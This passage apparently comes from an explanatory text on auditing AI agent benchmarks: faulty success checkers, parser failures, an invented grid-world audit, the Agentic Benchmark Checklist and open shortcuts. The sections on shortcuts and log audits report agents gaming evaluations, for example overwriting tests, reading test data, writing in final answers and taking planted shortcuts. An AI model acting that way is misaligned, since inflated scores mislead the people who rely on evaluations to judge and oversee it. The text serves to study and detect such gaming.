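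Success checks can also be too strict. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for both kinds of error in three benchmarks of simulated robot manipulation. One of them, RoboTwin 2.0, keeps a test scene only if a scripted expert passes the checker on it, which proves only that the checker accepts one way of doing the task. In the November 2026 audit, a language model wrote down what each instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code accepts. It then built situations in the simulator where the two should give different results and ran the unmodified checker on them. A second model judged pictures of the result without seeing the code.

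The audit found 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks, and two people examined the defects and confirmed them all. Forty of the defects gave credit for unfinished tasks. For example, one checker accepted a bottle that the robot had lifted but not shaken. The other 21 denied credit for finished tasks, such as one where the stapler lay on its mat but was turned by five degrees.

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored the same runs of published robot-control models. The repairs changed up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts. Scores mostly fell on two benchmarks and rose on the third, so lowering all scores to correct for inflation would have made the third benchmark's scores less accurate. No ranking changed, although the leader's margin on one benchmark shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. Scores on single tasks changed far more than the averages. On a bell-pressing task, one model's success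 rate fell from 95% to 20%, because the original checker had counted the task as done when the gripper stopped above the bell.

A success check can also rely on a false report. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in the clinical benchmark MedAgentBench that reports a change to a record without making it, and a grader that accepts the report as evidence that the change was made. The equivalent fault in a grid world would be a harness that prints "you pick up the key" while the simulator's state stays the same. Researchers who replay a solution should therefore compare the messages with the state. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats audits of the success check, the tools and the stored records as separate, with none able to replace another.

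### Tracing failed runs

In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran known answers through a set of software-repair tasks and got the wrong verdicts. The harness had not installed the official tests before applying each answer, so any model's results from it would have been meaningless. After the team fixed this, all five correct answers passed and all five empty ones failed.

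Zhong and colleagues' May 2026 suite also includes small browser tasks. Four Qwen models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters solved none of these in 576 runs. The failures the researchers examined included loops without progress and faults in the parser or interface. Three of the four models had no invalid actions, so rejected replies can't explain their scores of zero, although that count would not include misread actions. A stronger agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs, so the harness could record a success.

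Another model, Ministral, produced only invalid actions in 12 browser runs, while Google's Gemma produced no invalid actions in the same number of runs. An invalid-action rate of 100% is more likely to come from a format the parser can't read than from bad play.

Many failures have no clear cause even after an audit. Of 50 failed runs on larger web tasks, Zhong and colleagues traced nine to the parser or interface. For another 37, the available labels were too coarse to identify the cause, and the remaining four had incomplete logs.

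### An invented audit

The benchmark, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. The benchmark has 100 versions of the first two-key board, with its clue and its jamming door, and each key fits the door in half of them. The solution leaks in two ways. The action list shows "open door" only when the agent is beside the door holding the right key, and the right key has the same letter as the door. An unparseable reply ends the episode. The model solves 70 of the 100 boards.

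The auditor first confirms that the stored solutions pass and that empty runs and near misses fail. The auditor then runs the reference players. A player that picks a key at random solves 50 boards, while a script that relies on the list and another that matches letters each solve all 100. The auditor can already conclude that the model's 70% doesn't show whether it understood the clue.

Of the 30 failures, 12 ended with an unparseable reply. In the other 18, the model jammed the door or ran out of moves. A more lenient parser finds a move in 10 of the 12 replies, and the auditor reads those 10 to check that it found the intended move. The auditor then restores each board, enters the move and lets the model continue. The model solves 8 of the 10, which raises the score to 78%.

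For the last step, the auditor keeps the lenient parser and makes two changes, first separately and then together. In the first change, the auditor uses a decoy list that shows "open door" whenever the agent is beside the door. In the second, the auditor permutes the symbols so that the wrong key has the door's letter on half of the boards.

| Version | Boards solved | Compared with the lenient parser alone | Change in points, with 95% interval |
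|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | | |
| Lenient parser | 78 | | |
| Lenient parser, decoy list | 74 | 7 lost, 3 gained | −4 ± 6 |
| Lenient parser, permuted symbols | 73 | 8 lost, 3 gained | −5 ± 6 |
| Lenient parser, both changes | 52 | 29 lost, 3 gained | −26 ± 10 |

The re-parsing supports the narrow claim that the strict parser stopped this model on eight boards that it could have solved. Closing one leak, with either the decoy list or the permuted symbols, lowers the score by four or five points, which could be chance. Closing both lowers it by 26 points. With only one leak closed, the model could still use the other, so an auditor who tested each leak only separately might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses either. Chen and Chen's strongest ALFWorld agent similarly coped fairly well with blank observations or decoys, but not with both.

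The effects therefore can't be added up. The two separate losses total nine points, far short of the 26 lost when both changes are made. Making the changes one after the other doesn't separate their effects, because the loss attributed to each depends on the order. If the decoy list comes first, it seems to lower the score by 4 points and the permuted symbols by 22. In the reverse order, the symbols seem to lower it by 5 and the list by 21. Even the eight points gained from re-parsing depend on the leaks, since a recovered episode counts only if the model then chooses the right key. With both leaks closed, the lenient parser would probably add about five points.

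The final 52% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model may still be able to understand the clue. If it solved 43 of the 50 boards where the letters pointed to the right key and 9 of the 50 where they pointed to the wrong one, it would be following the letters even when the clue contradicts them. A run with neutral glyphs would show whether it can use the clue when there are no letters to follow.

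### Running the same boards each time

With 100 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for a score p is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

For a score of 70%, this gives a range of 61% to 79%. If the model had scored 70% on one set of 100 boards and 78% on a different set, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Running the same boards in each condition gives much more precise comparisons. Let b be the number of boards that the model solves only before a change, c the number it solves only after the change, and n the total. The change in the score is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

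√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the decoy list, b is 7 and c is 3, so the change is −4 points with a margin of about 6. With different boards in each condition, the margin would be about 12, and the auditor would need almost four times as many episodes to reduce it to 6. Using the same boards narrows the margin because 90 of them had the same result both times. Easy boards were solved in both conditions and hard ones in neither, so differences in difficulty no longer add noise.

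A few boards would change anyway, because a model's replies vary from run to run. Running one version twice shows how many.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. Its two conditions are task validity and outcome validity. A task violates the first if it is either impossible or solvable by a shortcut, and grading violates the second if it either rejects finished work or credits unfinished work.

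To build the checklist, Zhu and colleagues collected benchmarks that eight leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, and chose 17 that test agents. They drew on good practice in these benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, methods from fields such as software testing, and their own experience designing benchmarks.

They then assessed ten of the 17. SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench test programming and machine learning, and Cybench tests computer security. GAIA tests general assistance, τ-bench tests work with customers, WebArena tests the use of websites, and OSWorld tests the use of desktop programs. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table shows some of the largest errors in the versions available in mid-2025.

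| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks accept an answer that lists the whole database | An agent that does this scores 40% |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

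The first two rows show what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, while the last two show estimated errors in real agents' results, so the numbers are not comparable. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist while revising CVE-Bench, a security test, and removed an overestimate of 33 points.

The checklist is more useful for finding faults than for summarising them, because it gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, however important the item is. SWE-Lancer satisfied eight of the ten items on task validity, but one of the two it failed was isolating the agent from the tests, and that failure alone made a perfect score meaningless.

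### Shortcuts that no agent has taken

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026) argues that a shortcut in a benchmark is a flaw even if no current agent uses it. The study assesses separately whether a shortcut is available, whether the agent used it and whether it raised the score.

The study examined all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, and found an open shortcut in 24. The shortcut was in the scoring software in eleven tasks, hidden files or settings that the agent could read in eight, public answers in four, and predictable data in one. In one task, the agent was supposed to search for an efficient sorting network, but it submitted a published optimal design and received full marks. In another, the agent had to write a fast program for joining two tables. It could read a folder containing the expected results, but it ignored them and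 wrote a genuine program.

The figure of 24 is therefore a count of open shortcuts, not of cheating, although the study's abstract describes the same two-thirds as evidence of both. The study's main argument does not depend on how many agents cheated. If a benchmark is valid only as long as agents don't take an available shortcut, a stronger agent can make it invalid without any change to the tasks. In one constructed test, an agent had to work out which variables cause which others, but the data listed causes before their effects. A program that used this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. Across five cases with a suitable comparison, shortcuts added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases were selected, so they show how large the effect can be but not its usual size.

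There is also a good case for judging a benchmark by what agents actually do. If the agent never read the stored results for the table-joining task, its score is sound, and rejecting it would discard good evidence. Shortcuts are hard to remove from realistic environments without also removing things the task needs. Agents may also ignore a shortcut, as Engländer and colleagues found when they planted solutions in AppWorld.

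Reading the logs can be a good way to detect gaming. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve published scientific models. In a pilot with the original research code, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using the test data or writing in the final answers. In the main study, the agents could not reach the test data, and audits of their logs found no gaming. This result is credible because the AI auditors had caught every known case in the pilot. But the researchers had already closed the most important path to gaming, so the result is at least as much evidence for closing leaks as for trusting agents.

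Past behaviour is also a poor guide to other models and prompts. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), three open models often took shortcuts in software tasks, and telling them to write original solutions greatly reduced this with little loss of ability. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven frontier agents took planted shortcuts in 57.1% of runs on machine-learning tasks, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. A check of the logs can also miss cases. The July 2026 study's detector found 29 of 38 hand-labelled cases of copying, and an answer recalled from training may leave no trace in the logs.

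The logs are the best evidence of whether a shortcut affected an existing score. A benchmark that others will run on future models needs a stricter standard, and meeting it often takes little work. In the table-joining task, the designers would only have to move the expected results to where the agent can't access them. Rodionov applied the stricter standard even to existing scores by discarding every result from the leaky *ARC-AGI-3* harness.

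### What a report should contain

The invented audit would fit into a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failures by class | 12 episodes ended by unparseable replies and 18 lost through the model's moves; 9 illegal and 41 ineffective actions across all episodes |
| Rule for bad replies | An unparseable reply ends the episode; an illegal action uses up a move |
| Both denominators | 70 of 100 episodes (70%); 70 of the 88 without an unparseable reply (79.5%) |
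| Reference players | Random choice of key 50%; list-reading script 100%; letter-matching script 100%; oracle 100% |
| Scores under perturbation | 78% with the lenient parser; then 74% with the decoy list, 73% with permuted symbols and 52% with both |
| Saved material | Every prompt and reply, the parser and its version, the boards, and the simulator's state at each turn |

A reader who saw only the 70% would have no reason to suspect that the score falls to 52% once the leaks are closed.

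Few benchmarks report this much. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only MLE-bench reported statistical significance and only GAIA gave the result of a trivial player. To show what fuller reporting can reveal, they reworked the leaderboard of BIRD, in which models write database queries. About 12% of a sample of its reference answers were wrong. After allowing for these mistakes and for sampling error, they calculated that the top entry's true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth.

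Saved replies are the most useful item for other researchers, who can re-parse them without paying to run the model again, but only if the full text is saved. Zhong, Ye and colleagues record the parser's version and whether each reply parsed, but their public files replace some sensitive material with hashes, short codes computed from a text. Researchers can use a hash to check that a reply hasn't been altered, but they can't re-parse the reply from it.

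Replaying the moves also requires control over randomness and hidden state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 71 failed AppWorld runs. Controlling both changed whether the replay met a strict matching standard in 26 runs, but in only four when the standard covered just the final database and the success check. In a grid world, saving the random seed and the state before each reply should prevent most such mismatches. It also lets others restart an episode at the move the parser rejected.
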